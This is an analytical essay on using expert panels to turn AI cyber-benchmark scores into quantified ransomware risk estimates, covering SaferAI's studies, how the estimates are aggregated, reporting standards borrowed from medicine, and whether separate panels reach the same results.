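The experts also give a range for every answer, and the last step of the method is to combine the ranges. The team fits a curve to each one. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage it uses a PERT distribution, a related curve with a lowest value *a*, a highest value *b* and a most likely value *m*. Its mean is:

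mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely damage from a successful attack is $1 million, but the fitted curve runs from $0.2 million to $10 million. The mean is then about $2.4 million, which raises the baseline in the hospital example from $5 million to nearly $12 million a year. The most likely value is still $1 million, and the whole increase comes from the expert's view of the worst cases.

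A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each total uses only one expert's values, to avoid mixing different experts' ideas of the attack. The team can use the totals to make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $20 million a year". That 10% reflects the experts' uncertainty about average damage and doesn't account for how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates the risk when rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

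### Small errors and shared causes

Small errors in the same direction compound when the steps are multiplied. If experts understate each of five steps by 10%, the product is 41% too low (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If they overstate each step by 10%, it is 61% too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a panel that misjudges hospital security will probably err in the same direction at several steps.

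Steps can also depend on each other. The hospital example uses a 40% chance that a group encrypts the records once it has taken over the servers. If the expert who gave that figure misunderstood the question and estimated the chance for hospitals in general, it could be too low, because hospitals that lose control of their servers are likely to have weak defences elsewhere too. The correct figure might be 80%, which would double the expected damage to $10 million a year.

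For this reason, SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that experts need not consider the earlier steps as well, because an attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have. But they also say that attackers may use the tactics in a different order, and then considering only the previous step may miss some of the dependence between steps.

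The number of attempts can also depend on the chance of success. If a higher chance attracted new groups and raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, the model that solves task 3 would lead to $12 million in damage instead of $8 million. SaferAI's experts estimate the number of attackers at each level of AI capability, but the calculation does not link that number to the chance of success.

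### What nine experts estimated

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. There were ten factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. They followed the IDEA protocol, and experienced forecasters led the discussion online.

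The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The team points out that this may only be because a probability cannot exceed 1. Two experts with very different ideas of how capable the attackers are may therefore both say 90%.

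Experts who know they are uncertain should give wide ranges. To test whether they did, the team correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, which suggests that some were much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. However, the test uses the group's average as a guide to the truth, so an expert who was confident and right when everyone else was wrong would score badly.

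A few answers look like plain mistakes. One expert's value with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same value for all five tasks. Organisers could catch such answers with an automatic check after the first round, which would be worth doing with only nine experts.

Language models playing the part of experts estimated the other eight scenarios. With the AI systems of October 2025, the calculated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The team gives two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder the attackers, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges.

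The second reason is a flaw in the procedure, which can show a fall in damage even when an expert believes that AI makes attacks more harmful. In the invented damage figures, the baseline estimate had a most likely value of $1 million, a range of $0.2 million to $10 million and a mean of about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $2.4 million, the mean falls by 45% to $1.3 million.

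Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. This seems too generous where the simulated ranges are narrower than the baseline's, because that flaw can change how the scenarios rank as well as the size of the numbers.

### When models outgrow the benchmark

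In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% or 60% (the cyber study gives both figures). On BountyBench, scores rose from 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12.5% for OpenAI's Codex with o3. The study treats these October 2025 scores as the state of the art, but they are almost certainly out of date, given how quickly Cybench scores rose. Cybench may no longer meet the team's criterion that the best models score well below the maximum.

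When models saturate the test, the mapping still holds, but it stops at the hardest task. In the hospital example, every model that can solve task 5 gets the same result, $14 million a year, however much more it can do. For more capable models that figure is a minimum, provided that they do not make attacks less effective. The organisers could extend the curve beyond task 5, but no expert has made a judgement about that range.

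Other parts of the mapping also go out of date. Developers may train a model on the benchmark's tasks, which raises its score more than its ability to carry out real attacks. The experts base their idea of what a model that solves task 3 can do on the models they know, but a later model that solves it might have quite different strengths. Criminals change their methods, and defenders start to use AI, which the cyber models leave out.

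The obvious remedy is a harder benchmark, but the experts would then have to redo their 50 estimates, which takes weeks or months. Organisers could reduce the work by running the old and new benchmarks on the same models before the old one saturates. They would then know roughly which new task corresponds to task 5, and could ask the experts only about the harder new tasks. They should also put an expiry date on every mapping, since a developer has little reason to replace a mapping that keeps giving its new models the same result.

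### Useful numbers and false precision

Numbers make a risk model's mistakes easier to detect. For example, one of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also want to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results. A wrong prediction would show that something needed correcting, but it would not immediately identify the faulty estimate, because attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at once.

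Numbers also help a panel decide what to study next, because the organisers can calculate which estimate adds the most uncertainty to the total and commission a test for that step. With verbal ratings they could easily miss that uncertainty, because two experts can both call a risk "moderate" when one means $2 million and the other $20 million.

The strongest reason to use numbers is that a regulator or company could set a limit on expected damage, but false precision also does the most harm when such a limit applies. Suppose the limit is $6 million a year, and the panel's best estimate for a new model is $8 million. A provider that wants to release the model could lower each of the three step probabilities by 10% to get $5.8 million. Reviewers would struggle to prove that any of the three new values was unreasonable.

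Reporting a range makes this harder. If the plausible totals run from $2 million to $30 million, the panel has to admit it cannot tell whether the model is within the limit. A regulator could then require that nearly all of the range lie below the limit. That would give providers a reason to pay for better evidence, but also to look for experts who give narrow ranges.

Numbers of this quality are good enough to compare two AI models on the same pathway, or to find the step where a safeguard would help most. A risk model would need a record of correct predictions before it could be used to decide whether a company may release an AI model, and SaferAI's risk models do not have one yet.

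## What should the record of the exercise contain, and what is published today?

If a provider lowers a panel's estimates to get under a limit, reviewers can use a record of the original figures and the reasons for them to ask what new evidence justified each change. A second team could use the same record to repeat the exercise, and the organisers could revise one link when a new model or kind of attack makes it doubtful, without starting again.

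### What to write down

An auditor mostly needs the original answers and the reasons for them. A second team needs the exact materials, and someone updating the map needs to know which facts each judgment depended on. Together, these uses require roughly the following:

| Item | What the organisers should record |
|---|---|
| Question and definitions | The exact wording, the scenario, and any clarifications they gave during the exercise |
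| Recruitment | How they found experts, and how many they invited, lost or excluded, with reasons |
| Interests | Employers, funding and financial stakes, and who framed the question |
| Briefing papers | What the experts read, and whether they read it before or after the first round |
| Judgments | Each expert's first and second answers, under a codename and with a type of expertise |
| Reasons | How the trait leads to the next step, and what evidence would change the expert's mind |
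| Rejected links | Each link the panel considered and left out, and why |
| Dissent | The best argument against the group's result, and what kind of expert made it |
| Aggregation rule | How answers become a group result, and any change to the rule after the first round |
| Indicators | The version of the test and of the model, the tools the model had, and the date |
| Review | A date, and events that would reopen the link sooner |

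Refusals are easy to forget, but they can bias a panel. For the cyber study, SaferAI approached 43 experts and 34 did not take part. If most of those 34 thought the exercise was pointless because AI hardly helps attackers, the other nine experts' estimates would be too high, and no analysis of their answers would reveal the bias. Organisers can at least ask people why they are declining.

### One link, filled in

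The following invented entry covers one of the links from the hospital case, in which 12 experts first split over whether a model's planning ability helps a ransom gang break in:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the model works unattended, its ability to plan over long periods makes a break-in more likely, because it can try one route after another for days. |
| Scenario | A criminal group of about ten with an ordinary paid account attacks a regional hospital within 12 months of the model's release. |
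| Experts | Four model evaluators, three police investigators, three hospital IT staff, two risk analysts. One evaluator owns shares in an AI company. |
| First ratings | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 (median 6.5, split), for a claim that did not mention supervision |
| Change | Experts had pictured different set-ups, so the organisers divided the claim in two. |
| Second ratings | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 (median 8, no disagreement) |
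| Main reason | The group lacks the skill to choose a new route when one fails. |
| Main objection | A model that keeps trying for days is more likely to set off an alarm (police investigator, rating 6). |
| Could the harm occur without this step? | Yes, according to 11 of 12. The group could buy stolen passwords. |
| Rejected alternative | Planning when the criminals direct every step: median 3, left out because people then do the planning |
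| Rule | Include if the median is at least 7 without disagreement. The organisers fixed this before the first round. |
| Indicator | Share of multi-day break-in tasks completed without help in a simulated hospital network, test version 1.2, with the model version, tools and date |
| Review | After 12 months, or sooner if the provider changes its limits on unattended use or a new model doubles the score |

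The public entry can list the ratings in order, as here, but the full record should keep each expert's two ratings together so that readers can tell who changed their mind.

SaferAI published a record close to this for a narrower question. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully with a language model's help. As in the cyber study, the experts gave a separate answer for each of five benchmark tasks, here all from Cybench. An appendix prints every expert's first and second estimates, along with any reasons they gave.

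The appendix is detailed enough for a reader to check how the discussion changed the experts' estimates. For the easiest task, the average of seven estimates fell from 35.1% to 27.7%. The seven estimates fell by 51.5 percentage points in total, and 45 of those points came from expert 6, who went from 75% to 30%. But the appendix gives no reason beside either of that expert's figures, so the reader can't tell what persuaded them. Experts 2 and 6 also have no estimates for the third and fourth tasks. They may be the two experts whose answers the team removed for misreading the question, although it would then be odd that their earlier answers are still there. A short note in each empty cell would have explained why the estimate was missing.

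### Borrowing from medicine

Health researchers have used panels like these for decades but often report them badly. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, say that researchers have seldom systematically documented how Delphi studies are conducted. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list the usual omissions: how the organisers chose participants, what counted as consensus, how many people answered each round, how anonymity worked, and what feedback participants saw between rounds.

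ACCORD is a 35-item checklist for reporting any consensus exercise in health research, and 21 of the items are about methods. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* gives the reason for each item and a glossary of terms. Gattrell and colleagues developed the checklist with a Delphi panel, and their account of it is a good example to follow. They registered the project in advance and published the protocol. They report that they invited 133 people, 72 agreed, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. They also list their departures from the protocol, including small ones such as not randomising the order of the items.

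Two of their rules would suit a pathway panel particularly well. First, the team treated an item as new if they changed its meaning. Second, they recorded every change of wording and sent the panel a table of the changes. In the hospital case, the first rule would prevent the organisers from counting a rating of the original planning claim as support for either of the two claims that replaced it.

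An older guideline, CREDES, comes from palliative care. It requires researchers to justify using the Delphi method and any changes they make to it, and to test the briefing material beforehand for its effect on experts' judgments. They should also normally decide in advance what counts as consensus and what to do if the panel doesn't reach it. This is useful when linking capabilities to harms, because organisers who haven't planned for lasting disagreement may be tempted to add rounds until it disappears. *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, a national Delphi study, reproduces the CREDES checklist with page numbers showing where it covers each point.

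*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third guideline, DELPHISTAR, for use across disciplines, so it is probably the most natural starting point for a panel that combines police investigators, hospital staff and AI researchers. None of the three guidelines is an established standard, even in health. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that no reporting guideline for Delphi studies is widely adopted.

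The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation is a closer match for numerical estimates. It separates the group that plans an elicitation from the group that runs it. A company commissioning a panel about its own model could do the same. Whether or not it does, the record should state who framed the question.

The guidelines' items on recruitment, response rates, anonymity, feedback and consensus apply to AI almost unchanged. Gattrell and colleagues do not intend ACCORD for fields outside health, but an unexplained dropout matters just as much in a cyber panel. The guidelines contain nothing specific to AI models, so a pathway panel has to add the scenario, the mechanism behind each link, the versions of the model and the test, and the events that would reopen a judgment. It also has to record what it removed for security reasons, which clinical panels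 rarely have to consider.

### What five AI exercises published

The most relevant published exercises are the pilot, *Bench-2-CoP*, SaferAI's cyber study, the MIT Delphi, and a 2025 meeting at Oxford. Their purposes differ greatly, so not every gap in their records is a failing. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the Oxford meeting, where experts discussed how to sort AI systems into categories of expected harm and set the safeguards for each category in advance.

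| Item | Prandi and colleagues | Murray and colleagues (pilot) | Murray and colleagues (cyber) | Saeri and colleagues | Caputo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Lists of traits and risks | Exact wording and scenario | Scenarios and factors to estimate | Definitions and rating scales | Topics discussed |
| Recruitment | Fields of expertise | 20 invited, 11 accepted, 7 finished | 43 approached, 9 accepted | Channels and entry criteria; 272 took part, 214 finished | Four sectors, no numbers |
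| Interests | Authors' affiliations | Nine participants and their employers | Authors' affiliations | General statement, funder named | Authors' names |
| Individual judgments | None | First and second estimates | Summary statistics | Public data set | None |
| Reasons | None for single links | Beside many estimates | Extensive examples, full set promised | Comments in supplement | General arguments |
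| Dissent | None | Two opposing lines of argument | Spread of estimates, some outliers | Spread of ratings | Not attributed to anyone |
| Aggregation | None for the links | Average | Simulation, one expert at a time | Averages and a consensus rule | None |

The pilot has the best record of individual judgments, but it covers only one step of one pathway. Every answer also depended on a baseline of 25%, which readers could not check because it came from professional forecasters' estimates in a study that was unpublished at the time.

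Prandi and colleagues call their mapping a "deliberative, structured process", but they do not report how many experts took part, how many rounds there were or which links they rejected. Without these details, another team could not repeat the exercise.

A complete record is harder to publish for the cyber study because it is much longer. Nine experts making 50 estimates in each of two rounds produce 900 estimates, each with a range and reasons. Murray and colleagues said they would release the experts' reasons separately, along with the code and the prompts for the simulated experts. Few critics will read 900 entries, so it would help to sort them by how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total. The team has already calculated these contributions for its models.

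The MIT Delphi has the most informative account of recruitment. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 experts through those two, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They also report a flaw in their severity scale, which a later team can fix. After a pilot test, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the "severe" category at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no category to put it in.

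The Oxford memo is the hardest to use as evidence of what experts think. It lists 15 authors, but it doesn't list or count the participants or report any votes. The only consensus it describes is that the current division of responsibility between companies, governments and third parties is probably not the best one. It also recommends numerical estimates where feasible and representative scenarios elsewhere, but doesn't indicate how many participants agreed. This is normal for a memo meant to start a discussion, but a company that cited the memo as expert agreement on how to set thresholds would be overstating what it contains.

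The memo is more useful on when to reopen a judgment. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a model before training, at checkpoints during training, after training and after release. A released model may need a new assessment if a skilled malicious group emerges, someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or new tools make the model more capable. In a pathway record, the organisers could attach each of these events to the links it affects. For example, if someone found a new way around the safeguards, the organisers would reopen the judgment about the hospital group's access to the model, but not the estimate of how long the hospital takes to restore its backups.

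The published names also show how much the people involved in these exercises overlap. Malcolm Murray co-wrote the pilot, the cyber report, the Oxford memo and the MIT study. Many of the MIT study's authors also served on its panel. Of the pilot's nine named participants, three later co-wrote the cyber report and another co-wrote the pilot itself. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it makes agreement between the exercises weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of people would be. Readers can detect the overlap only where the organisers publish names.

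### What companies have to report

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each signatory must give the AI Office a *Model Report* before putting a model on the market. The report must describe how the signatory identified systemic risks and what its risk modelling found, including uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions could serve as review triggers if they are specific enough, such as "if the model completes a multi-day break-in without help" rather than "if capabilities increase substantially".

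Because the Code does not require a panel, a provider can submit a complete Model Report without any information about experts. If the provider did consult a panel, a summary of the risk modelling could still omit a split vote or a rejected link. The AI Office could ask for the full record, but only if the provider had kept one. The public sees less because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

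Companies' publications have tended to focus on test results. Murray and colleagues observe in the pilot that OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 contains many separate measurements of biological capability but does not translate them into real-world risk. In the cyber report, they describe the typical company framework as a set of if-then rules, in which a test result above a threshold triggers certain safeguards.

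Outsiders cannot tell from a threshold alone which scenario justified it. Suppose a company tightens its safeguards when a model solves half the tasks in a hacking test. The company may have chosen one half because experts thought hospital attacks become practical at that level, or because its current model scored well below it. For outsiders to know which, the company would need to publish the scenario, the kinds of experts it consulted, and their reasons for that threshold. It could publish all of this without revealing how to attack a hospital.

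### What to withhold

There are still good reasons to keep parts of a record private. It may contain details that could help an attacker, or unreleased test results that a company has shown the panel. Experts may also be less frank if their employers or a court can later read what they said.

The usual compromise is to publish names but separate them from answers. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming experts who consent, and suggests that an attachment could list their qualifications or conflicts of interest. The pilot does roughly this, naming participants in the acknowledgements and referring to experts by number in the appendix. On a small panel, however, readers may recognise an expert from the wording of their reasons. Organisers could paraphrase the reasons, let each expert approve the paraphrase, and group rare kinds of expertise into broader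 categories.

Saeri and colleagues also use anonymity to deal with conflicts of interest. They acknowledge that some panel members may work for organisations with a stake in AI, but argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit the influence of individual interests. This argument is only partly convincing, because anonymity protects an expert who wants to help an employer as much as one who wants to contradict it. Publishing separate average ratings for experts with and without a stake in the result would be a better check, if both groups are large enough to hide individuals.

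If the record contains dangerous details, the organisers could keep two versions. The full version would go to a regulator or a cleared reviewer. The public version would retain every link, the ratings, the type of expertise behind each rating and a reason in general terms. Each deletion would carry a label such as "attack method" or "trade secret", so that readers would know something was missing and could ask about it.

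The company should not decide alone what to remove, since it could easily label an embarrassing objection a security risk. An independent reviewer could compare the two versions, recalculate the group results and check a random sample of links against the experts' original answers. The reviewer should then publish a short statement on whether any deletion hides a dissent or a rejected link. Caputo and colleagues also want outside auditors to be able to evaluate companies' internal risk management, but warn that companies may capture the auditors. This danger is obvious if the company selects and pays the reviewer, so a regulator could choose the reviewer and bill the company.

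Some of the secret information will come from governments. Caputo and colleagues point out that governments are better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups and estimate what those groups can do. If a panel relies on an intelligence briefing, even the company may not be allowed to keep it. The record could then include a summary that the agency has approved, the date of the briefing, and a list of the links that depend on it, so that the organisers know which links to reopen when the agency changes its assessment.

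## Would a second panel reach the same result?

With a complete record, a second team could put the same questions to new experts. If they drew a different map, a regulator would have to ask how much of the first map came from the evidence and how much from the people who happened to be on the panel. Reliability is the degree to which a repeated exercise gives the same result, but people use the word for three different comparisons. Take the claim that a model's planning ability helps a ransom gang break into a hospital when the model works unattended:

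- **The same expert, later.** A police investigator rates the link 8 in March. Would she rate it 8 again in May if she had learned nothing new?
- **Members of one panel.** Do the other eleven experts also rate it near 8 before they have spoken to each other?
- **A separate panel.** Would twelve other people with the same kinds of expertise put the link on their map?

A panel can be internally consistent and still reach a different result from a second panel. Twelve people from the same professional circle may agree closely, and each may give consistent answers from month to month, but a panel from a different circle may still reject half the links they drew between capabilities and harms.

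Consensus reached by discussion does not show whether a second panel would agree or whether the experts would keep their ratings. If all twelve experts rate the link 8 after a meeting, they have heard the same arguments from the same speakers, so their ratings are no longer twelve separate pieces of evidence. Another panel might agree just as firmly on 3 because one of its members described how quickly a hospital's alarms go off. An investigator who moved from 4 to 8 during the meeting may drift back toward 4 a month later.

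The second round of a Delphi is not a retest either, because an expert who changes a rating between rounds may be inconsistent or may have learned something. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) examined such changes in a Dutch panel's ratings of 1,126 reasons for heart procedures.

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of a hospital risk team gave considerably different scores, and that different ways of combining the scores led to different priorities. They still think scoring by consensus may be best, because discussion brings out the members' differences and reasons. This is a good reason for a panel to meet, but organisers who want to measure agreement have to collect private ratings beforehand.

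### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two panels each fill in a map of 22 traits and four risks, which has 88 possible links. Each panel marks 21 links, and 14 of these are the same:

| | Panel B marks the link | Panel B leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A marks the link** | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| **Panel A leaves it out** | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| **Total** | 21 | 67 | 88 |

The panels agree on 74 of the 88 cells, or 84%, but both left 60 of those cells empty. Two panels that mark few links will agree on most empty cells whatever their views. If each panel had placed its 21 marks at random, they would have shared about 5 links and about 51 empty cells, which is 64% agreement.

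*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.841 − 0.637) / (1 − 0.637) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.56 is "moderate" on common scales, but that label doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on the map. The overlap between the two panels' maps is more useful. A third of each panel's links are missing from the other's map, and only 14 of the 28 links marked by either panel are on both.

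The map in *Bench-2-CoP* is the same size and has the same number of links, but only one team drew it. If a second team's map agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.56, the two teams might disagree about seven links that hardly matter, or the second team might drop the link from hallucination to manipulation, which alone would cut the published coverage of manipulation by more than half. Prandi and colleagues do not report how well their researchers agreed when they labelled the same test questions.

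### Three panels of doctors

Medicine has a much better test of whether separate panels agree. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the RAND/UCLA method three times in parallel for each of two procedures: hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels of nine for each procedure by stratified random sampling. Each panel independently rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9. The researchers then compared the panels in pairs:

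| Judgment | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary procedure necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The coronary panels agreed slightly more often about inappropriate procedures than about necessary ones, but the kappa for inappropriate procedures is far lower. Judging from the figures, the panels called only about one in twenty coronary scenarios inappropriate, so they would have agreed on nearly 90% of the scenarios by chance. The hysterectomy panels agreed much less often but had almost the same kappa, because they called many more scenarios inappropriate and so were less likely to agree by chance. Anyone who reports a kappa for an AI map should therefore also report how many links each panel marked and how many both marked.

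Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the operations. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, which presumably means that the proportion was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the criteria may help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves determine an individual's care.

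In a similar study, *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, three panels scored 2,894 scenarios, but the records of 1,020 patients matched only 259 of those scenarios. Agreement across the whole list could therefore come mostly from scenarios that rarely or never occur. An AI map has the same problem if many of its links would not be used in any realistic attack, so organisers should also calculate agreement for the links that most affect the final result.

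Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) are more positive about the method. They reviewed the studies of it and stated their conclusion in the title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. But whether a kappa of 0.5 is acceptable depends on the use. It would matter a great deal to a surgeon if one panel judged twice as many operations inappropriate as another.

Two AI panels will probably agree with each other less than these medical panels did. The doctors came from the same lists of nominees, rated the same ready-made scenarios and could draw on years of experience with the procedures.

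### Two hospital teams that wrote their own lists

A pathway panel has to decide what to list before it can rate anything. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from engineering, also involves making a list. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure on how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it would be, usually from 1 to 10. It then multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.

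Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how they recruited two such teams in 2009, from two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. They invited 70 people, and 14 took part. Each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises how the results differed:

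| Result | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-processes | 23 | 29 | Not given |
| Possible failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams agreed on the main steps of the process but not on which five failures were the most serious. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, concluded that identifying the steps was reliable, while the lists of failures and the scores were not. Two AI panels might well repeat this pattern. Both would see that the ransom gang has to get into the hospital's network and take over its servers, but they might name different traits of the model that help the gang do so.

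The second team's total was 3.9 times the first's. The lists were about equally long, so the difference probably comes from the scores. Multiplying scores makes small differences large. If one team's three scores for each failure were all 57% higher than the other's, the product would be 3.9 times as high. Raising one score from 3 to 4 when the other two are 8 increases the product from 192 to 256. Differences grow in the same way when the steps of a quantified risk pathway are multiplied.

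The two teams named about 83 different failures between them, and only a fifth were on both lists. Nobody can calculate a kappa for the lists, because there is no count of the failures that both teams considered and left out.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team 2 found 17 of the 50 failures on team 1's list, or 34%. If team 2's own list of 50 contained 34% of all failures, the total would be about 147, and about 64 would be on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find and that the teams searched independently. In practice, some failures are obvious to everybody, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both teams certainly missed some failures, such as omitted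 doses, which appeared in the trust's own incident reports.

According to Westgard, Shebl and her co-authors attributed the differences to the teams' experience, knowledge and perceptions. This is probably the main cause, but the teams worked at different hospitals, and some failures may really have been more common or more serious at one than at the other. A test of two AI panels can avoid this doubt by having both assess the same fictional hospital.

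### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The US nuclear industry had this problem with whole quantitative models. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level within a given period. Nuclear plant designers need this estimate to decide how much shaking a plant must withstand. Much of the input comes from experts because large earthquakes are rare. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, each carried out a major study.

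According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the results differed significantly. Experts within each study disagreed, and the two studies' average estimates of the hazard also differed. Much of the difference was in how the experts assessed uncertainty, including uncertainty about which scientific model was right. A few experts with very high estimates could also raise the Livermore average a lot.

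The regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a committee to find out what had gone wrong. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that the differences between such studies were due to procedure rather than technical matters. In a review of their report, the National Academies noted that serious discrepancies had arisen even though competent specialists did the work, so recruiting better seismologists would not have been enough.

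The recommendations of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee became known as the SSHAC process. It has four levels of study, with higher levels being more complex and costing more. Someone must clearly own the result. For simpler questions, this is a *technical integrator*, who weighs the evidence and the competing views. For harder ones, it is a *technical facilitator/integrator*, who also leads the experts' discussions and combines their judgments. The process includes peer review and detailed documentation. The committee tried out parts of it at workshops, including one on ground motion where the organisers collected the experts' estimates before, during and after the meeting.

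The committee's explanation is plausible, but the two original studies differed in many ways, so comparing them afterwards is weaker evidence than rerunning the procedure with one part changed. If the committee was right, two AI panels run by the same organisers may agree more than panels run by different organisations. Using the same facilitator, briefing and rule for combining answers removes much of the difference between the Livermore and EPRI studies.

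### The two groups in SaferAI's pilot

Of the AI exercises described so far, SaferAI's pilot study comes closest to a test with parallel panels. Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, but only to keep the discussions manageable. They put experts from the same organisation in different groups and included people from both the public and private sectors in each group.

The two-hour workshop took place online. In the scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted phishing messages to a large US company, gets in, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the malware step, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group could get around the model's safeguards. The organisers gave them the baseline of 25%.

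Both groups worked through the same five Cybench tasks, from easiest to hardest, assuming each time that the model could solve nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read a description and write down an estimate, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to give a final estimate. Seven experts completed the workshop, and the organisers later excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. The published appendix has seven experts' answers for the first two tasks and five for the others. Averaging the final estimates in each group gives:

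| Hardest task the model can solve | Time for the fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

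For a model that can solve the hardest task, group A's estimate is nearly three times the baseline and group B's is about one and a half times. If the rest of the pathway stayed the same, the expected damage would rise by the same factors.

The groups settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that contest puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development is messy, and that few people know how to use a model effectively for it. Both arguments are sensible. The groups had the same test results but disagreed about what those results mean outside the test, which is the inference gap.

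Averaging the two groups' answers hides how much they disagreed. The mean of the five final answers for the hardest task is 58.2%, but two experts answered 38% and the other three answered 70% or more. Murray and colleagues report that a model that masters all of Cybench would raise the chance of success to 40–65%, a range that contains none of the five answers. Their suggestion to treat group B's figures as a conservative lower bound goes too far, because group B was only the less worried of two small groups, and the true uplift could be lower than either group thought.

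Discussion sometimes brought a group's members closer together while widening the gap between the two groups. On the fourth task, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. On every task except the first and fourth, discussion changed the gap by less than two points.

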